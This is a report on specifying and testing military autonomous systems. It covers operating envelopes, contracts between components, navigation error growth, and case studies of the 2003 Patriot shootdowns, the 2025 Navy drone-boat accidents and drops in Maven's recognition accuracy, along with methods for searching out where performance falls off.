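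They conclude that existing methods cannot support broad claims about how such systems behave, but could support narrower ones if they mature. Their first recommendation is a bounded mission envelope, in which people trust a system only for a specific role, such as advising or planning, under stated assumptions. This depends on a specification problem that nobody has solved. They find that command and control is hard to specify this way, both because of the adversary and because the systems choose some of their own inputs while running and may gain new tools after testing.

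The paper draws on public documents, mostly American, British and NATO ones, so classified programs may already have better methods. It also includes no tests, and its account of the weaknesses of existing methods is mostly inferred from descriptions of the methods and the systems. Writing down the operational envelope is probably easier for a surveillance aircraft than for software that helps to plan a battle, because instruments can measure wind, visibility and jamming strength, though the aircraft's task and its enemy remain hard to bound.

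The objection to a narrow envelope is that the mission will soon extend beyond it. The Department of Defense partly shares this concern. It warns that restricting the conditions to make requirements easier to write may leave the requirements inadequate, and that nobody can fully know in advance what an autonomous system will encounter.

But a narrow envelope has the advantage that people can see when the mission has outgrown it. Commanders can tell from the 60-second limit that a jammed region is outside what the aircraft's makers promised. If the envelope had read "operates in all expected conditions", they could have sent the aircraft there without noticing any change. A broad statement of what the buyers hope for is still useful to designers, as long as it is separate from the limits that testers have to check.

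A narrow envelope creates work, because somebody has to revise it when the mission changes and decide which old test results no longer apply. It can also be too narrow. If crews have to break the wind limit every week to do their job, and nothing goes wrong, they will probably pay less attention to the other limits as well.

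## Matching expectations from component to system of systems

A written envelope helps only if the people who depend on it see it. Suppliers, builders and commanders usually work from different documents, so a limit that a supplier's engineers know well may never reach the commanders.

### How conditions get lost

Suppose a supplier cuts off the GPS signal to its navigation unit for 60 seconds, and the unit stays accurate enough to pass. The engineers record the duration, the temperature and the gentle path the aircraft flew. In its brochure, the supplier says the unit "works without GPS". The aircraft's builder writes "yes" next to GPS outages on a checklist. Staff at headquarters conclude that the aircraft can operate without GPS, and a commander plans a six-hour flight through jamming. The test was sound and nobody lied, but the brochure didn't mention that the test lasted only 60 seconds.

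People have good reasons to shorten claims. An aircraft has too many parts for anyone at headquarters to read every test report. A supplier has a commercial reason to put the claim on the first page and the conditions in an appendix. The supplier may also not know which conditions matter. *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation* (Ferreira, Medvidović and colleagues, 2010) points out that contractors sometimes cannot see enough of the environment in which their system will operate. For example, an engineer who does not know that jamming can last an hour has no reason to emphasize a 60-second limit.

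Information also gets lost between the commander and the supplier. The commander wants six hours of pictures, but that need may never reach the supplier as a requirement. *The System Engineering and Test (TSET) Approach for Unprecedented Systems* (Weiss, Roberts and Cross, 2009) lists the lack of a shared understanding among developers, testers and users as a problem in many programs. It cites an Air Force advisory board's remark that the service "buys systems in isolation" but does not use them that way.

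Tests at each level can all succeed without revealing the problem. The Department of Defense warns that subsystems may appear to perform well separately and then prove ineffective together. One reason is that a team testing the camera before the navigation unit is ready will feed it simulated positions, which are probably perfect. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, explain that an ideal stand-in works whatever the part under test does. Such tests therefore miss failures in which that part upsets the conditions a real neighbouring component needs to work.

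### The overlap of the parts' envelopes

If a system needs all of its parts, it can work only where every part works. Its envelope is therefore at most the overlap of theirs:

E(system) ⊆ E(1) ∩ E(2) ∩ … ∩ E(n)

Suppose an aircraft's navigation unit works from −20 to 50 °C, its camera from −10 to 40 °C and its battery from 0 to 45 °C. The aircraft can work from 0 to 40 °C at most, a narrower range than any of the three suppliers promised.

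The range of conditions that every part can handle can shrink quickly as parts are added. Suppose each of four parts can handle 90% of the conditions in a mission. If all four fail in the same conditions, the system can still handle 90%. If their weaknesses are unrelated, it can handle about 66%. If no two parts fail in the same conditions, it can handle only 60%. With ten parts and unrelated weaknesses, the figure is 35%, so a system can fail in most of a mission's conditions even when each part handles 90% of them.

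The rule has an exception for backups. An aircraft that can navigate either by GPS or by comparing the ground with stored images needs only one of them to work, so its navigation envelope includes all conditions in which either method works. One part can also protect another, as a heater protects a battery, and then the relevant temperature is the one at the battery rather than outside.

Parts can also interfere with each other, which makes the system's envelope smaller than the overlap of the parts' envelopes. If the navigation computer warms the camera by 8 °C, the camera reaches its limit of 40 °C when the outside air is 32 °C. Both suppliers' figures remain correct, but the aircraft's maximum operating temperature is 8 °C lower than the camera's.

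Damera and colleagues describe a less obvious case, a warehouse robot that must stay at least 0.40 metres from a worker crossing its path. Its perception software locates the worker accurately only while the robot turns slowly, because in faster turns the camera image and the laser scan do not line up. A separate local controller sets the robot's speed and turning rate. If the controller turns the robot sharply away from the worker, the perception software may not locate her accurately enough for the robot to avoid her. The controller can still meet its own requirement in this case if that requirement covers only the trip and the clearance.

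Comparing temperatures or floor surfaces would not reveal this limit, because it concerns how one part behaves towards another. The surveillance aircraft could have the same problem. If the navigation unit's supplier tested it in gentle flight, but the flight software makes hard turns to escape a missile, the unit may perform worst when the aircraft is in danger.

### "Works without GPS"

The navigation unit shows how far expectations can diverge. Without GPS, it measures the aircraft's acceleration, adds the measurements up to get velocity, and adds up the velocity to get position. USAFA's *Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation*, a US Air Force Academy course text, describes what happens if the accelerometer has a bias, meaning a constant error. The velocity error grows in proportion to time, and the position error grows with the square of time:

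position error ≈ ½bt²

Here b is the bias and t is the time since the unit lost GPS. In the invented example, b is 0.005 m/s², about one two-thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. The position error is 9 metres after 60 seconds and 900 metres after 10 minutes, so it grows a hundredfold when the duration grows tenfold.

By the same formula, the error reaches a tolerance d after a time √(2d/b). The table compares what four groups could mean by "works without GPS". All its figures are invented or calculated from the invented bias.

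| Who | What they expect | How long the unit "works" |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the navigation unit | Passing a 60-second test | 60 seconds |
| Operators of a partner system that flies to reported locations | Error of at most 10 m | 63 seconds |
| Makers of the camera subsystem | Error of at most 50 m | 141 seconds |
| Commander | Useful pictures for a whole flight | 6 hours |

The commander expects 360 times as long as the supplier promised. The smaller differences can also cause trouble. In a 100-second outage the error reaches 25 metres, so the camera team would report a success while the partner system received locations with two and a half times the error it can accept.

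Even the partner's 63 seconds is too long, because it assumes that navigation is the only source of error. If the camera's aim can add 6 metres, only 4 metres are left for navigation, and the unit uses those up in 40 seconds. Damera and colleagues identify this as a common integration failure, in which the designer of one part treats another part's figures as exact and current when they are neither. The age of the data matters as much as its accuracy. If the target is a truck moving at 10 metres per second, a picture that arrives one second late uses up the whole 10 metres.

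The formula has several limits, most of which make it optimistic:

- It covers one direction. With the same bias in both horizontal directions, the total error is about 13 metres after 60 seconds, and the partner's tolerance runs out after 53 seconds, before the supplier's test would have ended.
- It assumes a perfect start. If the velocity estimate is wrong by 0.1 metres per second when GPS disappears, that adds 6 metres in the first minute.
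- It assumes that the unit knows which way is down. The unit has to subtract gravity from its measurements, so a tilt error of 0.03 degrees has about the same effect as the bias.
- It leaves out the gyroscopes, which track the aircraft's orientation. A gyroscope that drifts by 1 degree per hour adds only 1.7 metres in the first minute, but about 1,700 metres in ten, because that error grows with the cube of time.
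- It treats the bias as constant, although VectorNav, a maker of navigation units, notes that it varies.

Over hours, the formula instead overstates the error, giving more than 1,100 kilometres for a six-hour flight. If the unit's software accounts for the curvature of the Earth, a position error also shifts the unit's estimate of which way is down, which pushes the position estimate back. The error then swings back and forth about every 84 minutes, an effect called Schuler oscillation. This limits the error from the accelerometer bias alone to about 6.5 kilometres, but errors from the gyroscopes can keep growing. The formula estimates the accelerometer's share reasonably well for about ten minutes, by which point it is about 5% too high.

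A better accelerometer would not satisfy the commander. Reducing the bias to a tenth of its current value would extend the partner's limit from 63 seconds to 200, because the time grows only with the square root of the improvement. The aircraft needs another way to find its position, and the builder will not know that as long as the checklist item is marked "yes".

### Assumptions and guarantees

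Contract-based design is a way to keep conditions attached to claims. For each part, engineers write down assumptions about what the part will receive from its surroundings and neighbours, and guarantees about what it will do in return. These are engineering statements rather than legal agreements, although a buyer could put them in a purchase contract. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026), a paper on layered control systems, gives a compact definition. A contract is a pair (A, G), and a component satisfies it if, for every behaviour the component can produce,

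w ∈ A ⟹ (w, x) ∈ G

where w is the input from outside and x is the component's internal state. In words, whenever the inputs meet the assumptions, the behaviour meets the guarantees.

The next table gives sample contracts for the surveillance aircraft, with invented figures. The navigation figures come from the simple formula, which leaves out the other errors a real supplier would have to allow for.

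| Level | Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Component: GPS receiver | Jamming at the antenna stays below a stated strength, and nobody broadcasts false signals | Reports a position, or reports within 1 second that it has none |
| Subsystem: navigation unit | The receiver reports a loss of signal within 1 second; GPS was available for the previous 10 minutes; the aircraft makes no hard turns | Position error of at most 4 m for 40 seconds after the loss, and 9 m for 60 seconds |
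| System: aircraft | Navigation error is at most 4 m for 40 seconds; the camera adds at most 6 m | Locates stationary objects to within 10 m for the first 40 seconds of an outage, and labels every location with its estimated error |
| System of systems: aircraft, headquarters and partner system | Every location arrives with its estimated error and the time of the picture | The partner receives only locations accurate to within 10 m, and none after 40 seconds without GPS |

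A reader can check the table from bottom to top. Each assumption about another part should match a stated guarantee, and each assumption about the outside world should match the mission. In the new conflict, jamming may last for hours, so headquarters would have no locations to pass on for most of the flight. The contracts let the commander see this problem before take-off, though they do not solve it. He would need a shorter version of the table, written as a statement of limits for operators.

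Contracts also help when somebody replaces a part. A replacement meets the old part's contract if it works under at least the same conditions and guarantees at least the same performance. Suppose a new navigation unit is twice as accurate but needs 20 minutes of GPS before an outage instead of 10. It does not meet the old contract, and an aircraft that flies in and out of jamming could perform worse with it.

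One weakness of this definition is that the contract requires nothing of a component when an assumption fails. If the navigation unit guarantees accuracy only during outages of up to 60 seconds, it could report any position in the 61st second, however inaccurate, and still satisfy its contract. Engineers therefore need an additional guarantee for conditions outside the normal limits, such as that the unit will warn the aircraft that the position is no longer reliable.

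Damera and colleagues propose calculating a missing part's contract instead of leaving an engineer to write it. Given the contracts for the whole system and all the other parts, an operation called the quotient gives the least demanding requirement for the missing part that still makes the system work. The earlier subtraction was a simple version of this. The partner needs 10 metres and the camera uses 6, so the navigation unit gets 4. The full calculation also carries over the neighbours' assumptions, such as the limit on how fast the warehouse robot may turn. Engineers can rerun it when a neighbour's contract changes.

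In their case study, a language model writes the robot's controller. A human engineer might learn about the turning limit in a design review, but the model designs only for the task description it receives. It can also produce new versions faster than an integration team can investigate them. Omissions in a requirement are therefore more likely to remain until the parts are integrated.

The paper also includes a rule for assigning failures. A broken guarantee counts against a component only if the component's assumptions had held up to that moment. This gives suppliers a reason to write their assumptions down, but also to assume too much. A supplier that assumes clear skies, level flight and no jamming will rarely be at fault, even though its unit will seldom be useful. The buyer has to compare the assumptions with the mission and reject any that the mission will break.

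Contracts are hardest to agree at the system-of-systems level. The aircraft's builder can demand figures from its suppliers, but a partner system may belong to another service or another country, with its own budget and schedule. There may be no one with the authority to make both sides accept the same contract.

### What contracts leave out

Parts that each satisfy their contracts can still produce emergent behaviour when they interact. For example, two surveillance aircraft may both have orders to stay directly above the same truck and at least 500 metres from other aircraft. They may drive each other away in turn, so that neither watches the truck for long. Engineers could find this conflict by combining the two contracts, but only if somebody had thought to write a requirement for the pair.

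Such surprises are more likely when the systems come from different suppliers. Weiss and colleagues wrote in 2009 that air vehicles from one contractor had never collaborated autonomously with sea vehicles from another, and that nobody knew how they would perform together. Ferreira and colleagues add that the members of a system of systems may be at different stages of development. For example, a mature aircraft may have to work with a prototype boat whose software changes every month, so the results of a joint test can soon be out of date even if the aircraft stays the same.

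Components that use machine learning raise a different problem, because their makers may not know what assumptions to write. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vision system trained to recognize stop signs. It may instead react to a certain shade of red, so that the vehicle stops for anything of that colour. A maker who didn't know this could not have written "assumes no other red objects". The training data give some indication of where the component should work, but they do not show which features it uses.

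One response is to measure how often a learned component satisfies its contract. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines the probability that a system satisfies a contract across a given distribution of scenarios. That probability depends on the scenarios, so a new mission can change it even if the component stays the same.

The probability of satisfying a contract can also be misleading, because a run in which the assumptions fail counts as satisfying it. Suppose jamming breaks the navigation unit's assumptions on 90% of flights, and the unit misses its guarantee on half of the rest. It fails its contract on only 5% of flights, so the probability of satisfaction is 95%. Buyers should therefore ask both how often the assumptions hold in the intended mission (10% here) and how often the guarantee holds when they do (50%).

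Some components continue to learn during use. *Bounded Coupled AI Learning Dynamics in Tri-Hierarchical Drone Swarms* (2026) adds the requirement that a contract must hold throughout learning, not just for one fixed version. The component then needs a safety margin large enough to cover the changes, and a test of the current version isn't sufficient evidence that later versions will meet the contract.

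### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On the night of 22 March, a missile hit a British Tornado with a crew of two as it returned to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April, two Patriot missiles destroyed an F/A-18C flown by US Navy Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

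The Patriots were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, and they did it well. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The battery in Kuwait mistook the Tornado for one of these missiles.

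The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. One was the Patriot computer's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles. Programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria might be reasonable for a battery that could face any of those missiles and few friendly aircraft, but they were dangerous near a busy air base.

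The computer also factored in whether the object answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded query that equipment on friendly aircraft is designed to answer. The Tornado's IFF equipment had passed a check before engine start but did not answer the battery's signal. The inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely reason, and the cockpit might not display such a failure. Aircraft without working IFF had a procedure to follow, but the crew could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

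The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay with another battery and lacked a full picture of nearby aircraft. They also had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought the poor communications might have contributed to this. It also thought a better picture would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as friendly.

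The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on recognizing false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The Defense Science Board found similar problems across the force. Planners tended to assume that air defence systems routinely shared data and agreed on what they were tracking, but a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq its nine missile engagements took place among 41,000 coalition flights.

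That ratio affects how many alarms are false. Suppose the batteries misclassify one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights, they would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. With 900 missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false. The software would be equally accurate in both cases, but "trust the system" would be much better advice in the heavier attack than in Iraq.

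A human decision provides less protection than it seems to if the crew have learned to trust the machine. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) reports that many military systems rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but that testers generally don't check this assumption effectively. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and its operators catch 10% of its errors. Together they are right 95.5% of the time. An AI that is right only 90% of the time, with operators who catch 80% of its errors, reaches 98%, but it would score lower in a test of the software alone.

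American and British investigators emphasized different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's equipment and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules. Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the inquiry's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The two findings are compatible. The inquiry agreed that a reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement, but the failure of its radio equipment was fatal only because the criteria, the training and the missing communications left so little other protection.

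Some of these factors were ordinary faults and delays. The power failure, if that is what it was, could have happened in any war, and the late communications equipment was a transport problem. The evidence of mismatched expectations is strongest for the threat criteria, the crew's training and the assumption that systems shared data. It is also strong for IFF, because the Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form had performed very poorly in Iraq and in many earlier exercises. People were therefore relying on it despite evidence from those exercises that it was unreliable. The F/A-18 case is less clear, since the board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

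The board recommended giving operators more control. This would help when many friendly aircraft are flying, but could slow the response to the heavy missile attacks the automatic mode was intended for. A crew needs to know which situation it is in. In March 2003, the battery near the Tornado's base lacked the equipment that would have made this clearer.

### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

Two accidents in US Navy tests in 2025 involved boats whose hulls and autonomy software could come from different companies. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a harbour in California when the uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. In July, one uncrewed boat stalled during a test, and another ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. Reuters, which described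 both accidents in August 2025, reported that BlackSea Technologies had built the towed boat and that the boats in the collision came from BlackSea and its rival Saronic.

An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. A mismatch between suppliers could explain those breakdowns, but so could an ordinary bug or a lost radio link, and the account is only one person's summary.

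The towing accident is better documented. A Navy command told reporters that the boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. A passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), adds that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the boat's autonomy mode. The software came from L3Harris, a defence contractor, which said the operator was not its employee.

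The operator's mistake was ordinary, but its consequences depended on how the boats interacted. According to Manson, the software was supposed to keep the boat 80 metres away from all other objects. This rule is sensible in open water, but a boat on a tow rope cannot follow it. The boat sped up and slowed down, crossed back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it. The captain had no way to take control.

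The towing crew expected a passive boat, while the software, once active, operated as if the boat were free to move. The safety lock kept these expectations from conflicting, but a single remote message could open it. A contract for towing would have included the assumption that autonomy stays off while the rope is attached, and an engineer would then have had to ask who guarantees that. After the accident, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently. Both changes address how the boat interacts with the people around it, rather than how well the software steers.

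There is much less evidence about the July collision. Officials were trying to fix a software fault in the stalled boat when the other boat hit it. The moving boat's software may have relied on other vessels to keep moving or broadcast their positions, which would be a mismatch. Or it may have failed to detect an obstacle that it should have avoided under its own requirements, which would be an ordinary fault. Reuters does not report which happened, or whose software was steering. The Pentagon later paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, but Reuters reports no official reason, so the pause does not establish whose software failed.

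## Testing to find where performance falls off

Suppose the surveillance aircraft completes 40 test flights in quiet airspace with GPS working throughout. Those flights are good evidence that the next flight of the same kind will succeed, but they don't show how much worse conditions could get before the aircraft failed. To find out, testers have to make the flights harder until it fails and record the conditions at that point.

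People need less of this testing than machines do. *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy* (Wojton, Porter and colleagues, 2019) points out that an 18-year-old can presumably walk on sand, snow and asphalt, because people have a general method of walking. A machine that walks well on asphalt may have no such method, so testers need evidence of how it walks on sand and snow too.

### Recognition software in new conditions

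In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well in ideal conditions, with data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, and was right only about 25% of the time.

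The 90% in the headline is the program's own estimate of how often it was right, not a measured accuracy. Defense One gives no accuracy for the original conditions, so the size of the drop is unknown. Its cause is also unclear, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. Testing every combination of their old and new settings would have taken eight tests and separated their effects. Simpson blamed the training data, which is plausible but doesn't identify the kind of image that was missing.

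The gap between 90% and 25% matters in itself, because software that reports high confidence where it is usually wrong gives users no sign that they have left the conditions in which it works well. Testers should therefore record the software's confidence as well as its answer in each condition.

The other well-known figures concern Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images. York (2024) repeats Bloomberg's figures in *NYT*, an article for the Kyiv Independent. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and only 30% in snow. York doesn't mention false alarms or give a figure for soldiers in snow, who may also have done worse.

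Katrina Manson, whose book on Maven also describes the drone-boat accident, gave more detail in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. The accuracy of algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, and the algorithms could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. The scores began to recover after the vendors retrained the algorithms on new images, which took time.

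All these figures describe software that vendors have since changed, though Air Force Times was still citing the 2024 figures in spring 2026. The two accounts may also share sources, because Manson covers Maven for Bloomberg. The figures are good evidence that a change in surroundings can halve a program's accuracy, but Maven's accuracy today may be different.

Maven also advises people and does not act by itself. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes Maven's automated target recognition from the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines the recognition results with other data. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, classes the platform as a decision support system. If the software mislabels a snowy image, an analyst can discard it, but an autonomous aircraft that used the same software to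 choose which vehicle to follow would follow the wrong one.

### A million combinations

A good checklist would include ordinary conditions such as snow, jungle and a steeper camera angle, but testers also have to consider how they combine. Ten factors with four settings each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Testing them all at one flight a day would take almost 2,900 years. A simulator that needs one minute per run would take about two years on one computer, or less than 18 hours on a thousand. With five more factors, the thousand computers would also need about two years.

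Testers can do much better if most failures depend on only one or two factors. Ten factors with four settings each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of settings, which makes 720 in total. Each test covers 45 of these combinations, one for each pair, so a careful design can cover all 720 in 28 tests. The first 16 tests cover every combination for each pair among five of the factors exactly once. In these tests, each of the other five factors copies the settings of one of the first five. The only combinations left out are those in which a factor and its copy have different settings, and 12 more tests cover them.

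A design like this can easily miss a failure that needs three conditions together. Suppose that when GPS is jammed, the aircraft navigates by comparing the ground with stored images. Over snow, it can still find roads by day but not at night, so it fails only when jamming, snow and darkness are combined. Three factors with four settings each have 64 combinations, and 28 tests can include at most 28 of them, or 44%. Covering every combination of three settings would take more than 64 tests.

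Pairwise designs have other gaps. They try most conditions only once or twice, so they will usually miss a fault that appears on one flight in ten. They also cover only the settings on the list. If the list has winds of 10, 20, 30 and 40 knots, no test will reveal a vibration that occurs only at 25. And when a test fails, any of its 45 pairs could be responsible, so finding the cause takes more tests.

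Testers normally fill such gaps by interpolation. If an aircraft is stable at 20 and 30 knots, they assume it is stable at 25. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense's testing office, warns that this is unsafe for machine learning systems, because their behaviour often changes chaotically after small changes in input and no underlying theory predicts where. Testers can still interpolate the aircraft's stability between tested speeds, but they may not be able to do the same for the performance of the software that interprets its images.

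### Twenty-nine flights without a failure

Testers who have seen no failures often want to know how low the failure rate must be. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can claim a failure rate below p with 95% confidence when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
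| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below one in a million | About 3 million |

The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of 10% or more would get through 29 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 10%. If a test plan allows one failure, the same 10% claim needs 46 trials.

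The last row of the table shows why trials alone cannot establish that a disaster is rare enough. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) notes that the US military fields systems containing explosives only after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic failure below a threshold, typically one in a million or one in ten million, which is too low for anyone to confirm directly by running trials.

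The rule also assumes that the system stays the same throughout, that testers notice every failure, and that one trial's result does not affect another's. Sending 59 identical aircraft through the same scenario is closer to one trial than to 59 because, as Sparrow and colleagues warn, machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way. Repeating a simulation that has no random element adds no evidence.

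Above all, the trials must be a random sample of the conditions in the mission. Suppose a hypothetical aircraft fails whenever it is jammed, and 2% of flights in its current mission are jammed. It has about a 30% chance of completing 59 flights without a failure, and the testers' claim of a failure rate below 5% would be correct for that mission. In a war where the enemy jams every flight, the failure rate would be 100%.

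Testers can reweight old results if they know how common each condition will be in the new mission. An adversary can prevent this by creating the conditions in which the system fails, for example by using camouflage. Air Force Times quotes Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, as saying that automatic targeting can capture less than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged." A high score against vehicles parked in the open would not have predicted this limit.

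### The case against sampling missions

In a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, Sparrow and colleagues argue that even without an enemy, testers cannot draw a representative sample of situations, however many tests they run. A situation for an autonomous system includes the weather and terrain, but also its mission, the contents of its memory and the actions open to it. Nobody is likely to know how often each combination will occur.

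One proposal is for testers to search for the situations in which the system performs badly and record what happens inside it, so that they can explain each failure. They would then combine all the available evidence into an argument that the system is dependable, as engineers already do for aircraft and medical devices.

The fatal accident in 2018, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars failed to stop for a pedestrian, illustrates the need for internal records. Before investigators had finished, Sparrow and colleagues listed several possible reasons. The software might have mistaken her for a plastic bag, or predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have identified the hazard correctly but left the braking to the driver, because the designers wanted to avoid constant false alarms. Testers who knew only that the car hadn't stopped would not know whether to vary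 the objects in the road, the speed of the pedestrians or the alarm threshold.

Explaining why performance falls off also shows whether engineers can extend the system's limits. In Sparrow and colleagues' example of a radar that detects moving vehicles, fast targets stand out clearly from the background, so missing them indicates a fault that engineers should be able to fix. With slow targets, wind can cause false alarms, and raising the detection threshold to reduce them makes the radar miss more real vehicles. Some stationary targets look the same to the radar as the objects around them. Perhaps no design can distinguish them, in which case commanders have to plan around that limit.

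Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) add in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, another IDA paper, that testers can't make inferences about untested situations if they can't see how a system makes decisions. They note that commercial secrecy has already hidden the workings of several systems that would otherwise have been visible, and recommend that testers obtain rights to the decision software.

The argument against sampling is strong for software that interprets complex scenes, but not for every system with some autonomy. Sparrow and colleagues exempt systems such as anti-lock brakes, which respond to a few simple measurements. A supply truck that drives the same road for a year also faces a fairly predictable mix of conditions, at least until someone attacks it. Searching also has a weakness that sampling doesn't, because a search that finds no failures gives no failure rate. The paper concedes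 that efficient searching may not be enough and describes much of the necessary instrumentation and simulation as an open challenge.

In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends designed experiments, which vary several factors at once according to a plan, and describes test coverage as the most important challenge that such statistical methods can address. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that these experiments can guarantee adequate coverage of an autonomous system's possible states. Both views can be right for different parts of the same system. A designed experiment works well for measuring how wind affects battery life, because the effect changes smoothly, but it is much less reliable for finding the scene that causes a camera-based system to fail.

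### Searching for the edge

The simplest search varies one factor. In the invented navigation example, the aircraft's position error is about ½ × 0.005 × t² metres after t seconds without GPS, and its camera needs an error of at most 50 metres. Suppose testers don't know this formula but have seen the aircraft pass at 60 seconds and fail at 600. They try the midpoint, 330 seconds, and the aircraft fails, so the edge is earlier. They keep halving the interval, and six tests place the edge between 136 and 144 seconds. Testing at equal intervals to the same precision would take about 60 tests.

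Halving works only if performance keeps getting worse in one direction. With several factors, the edge becomes a surface, and there may be separate pockets of failure. Boundary-search software therefore runs a simulation many times and looks for places where the result changes rapidly. It can fit a simpler statistical model to the results so far and use that model to choose the next runs.

*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) describes one example, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which places the real autonomy software in a virtual environment and searches for conditions in which the software performs poorly or is very sensitive to its inputs. Testers use the results to decide which physical tests to run first, then use those tests to improve the simulation.

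The Department of Defense says the main burdens of boundary searches are building sufficiently realistic models and connecting them to the statistical tools. A search can also miss a small pocket of failure, because performance doesn't change rapidly until a run lands inside it. Random variation is a useful supplement, in which a computer varies the lighting, terrain, sensor noise and other factors within ranges that testers choose, although most of those runs will be far from any boundary.

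### Giving the environment a goal

Adversarial testing looks for the conditions that do the most damage. Haugh and colleagues suggest treating the environment as a "thinking adversary" in a game. A learning program controls the weather, obstacles or enemy actions in a simulation and is rewarded when the autonomous system fails. Over many rounds, the program gets better at causing failures, while the system can learn to counter them. For the surveillance aircraft, the program might find that jamming for 50 seconds, stopping briefly and starting again causes more trouble than one long outage, because the navigation unit never has time to correct itself. The written 60-second limit would not exclude this attack.

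People who know the mission have to check the results. A program rewarded only for finding failures may return conditions that can't occur. Haugh and colleagues give the example of heavy rain at −40 °C. The reviewers also need to estimate how likely the remaining conditions are. In war this depends partly on how easily an enemy could create them, so a condition that is rare in nature may still deserve a high priority.

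According to the Department of Defense, adversarial testing requires specialized staff and infrastructure, and repeated physical tests can wear out equipment, so programs may need spare systems. The simulated adversary may also behave differently from the real one. For example, if it can only change a jammer's power, testing will not reveal failures caused by false GPS signals.

Enemies also adapt after a test ends. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how quickly an adversary can find a new way to exploit a system and how quickly its owners can respond. If red teams (testers who play the enemy) need two weeks to find a new jamming pattern and the supplier needs three months to counter it, the aircraft will be vulnerable most of the time. Testers would miss this if they only listed the attacks it had already survived.

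### Real aircraft and simulated enemies

Live, virtual and constructive testing combines real equipment with simulation. The Department of Defense uses "live" for real systems in real places, "virtual" for simulated systems, often operated by people, and "constructive" for computer models. For example, a real aircraft might fly over a test range while an operator in a simulator controls a second one and a computer adds forty enemy vehicles and a jammer. The real aircraft's software would lose its GPS input as if the jammer were real, but GPS would not be disrupted for nearby airports.

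The department advises starting with mostly constructive tests and adding real equipment as the system matures. The autonomy software can also fly on cheaper substitutes before it is installed on the operational aircraft. The guidebook suggests moving from simulated physics to a small drone and then to the X-62A, a modified fighter jet. The savings can be large, but connecting the simulated and real parts is difficult, the tools are expensive, and a supplier may refuse to hand over its software unless the contract requires it.

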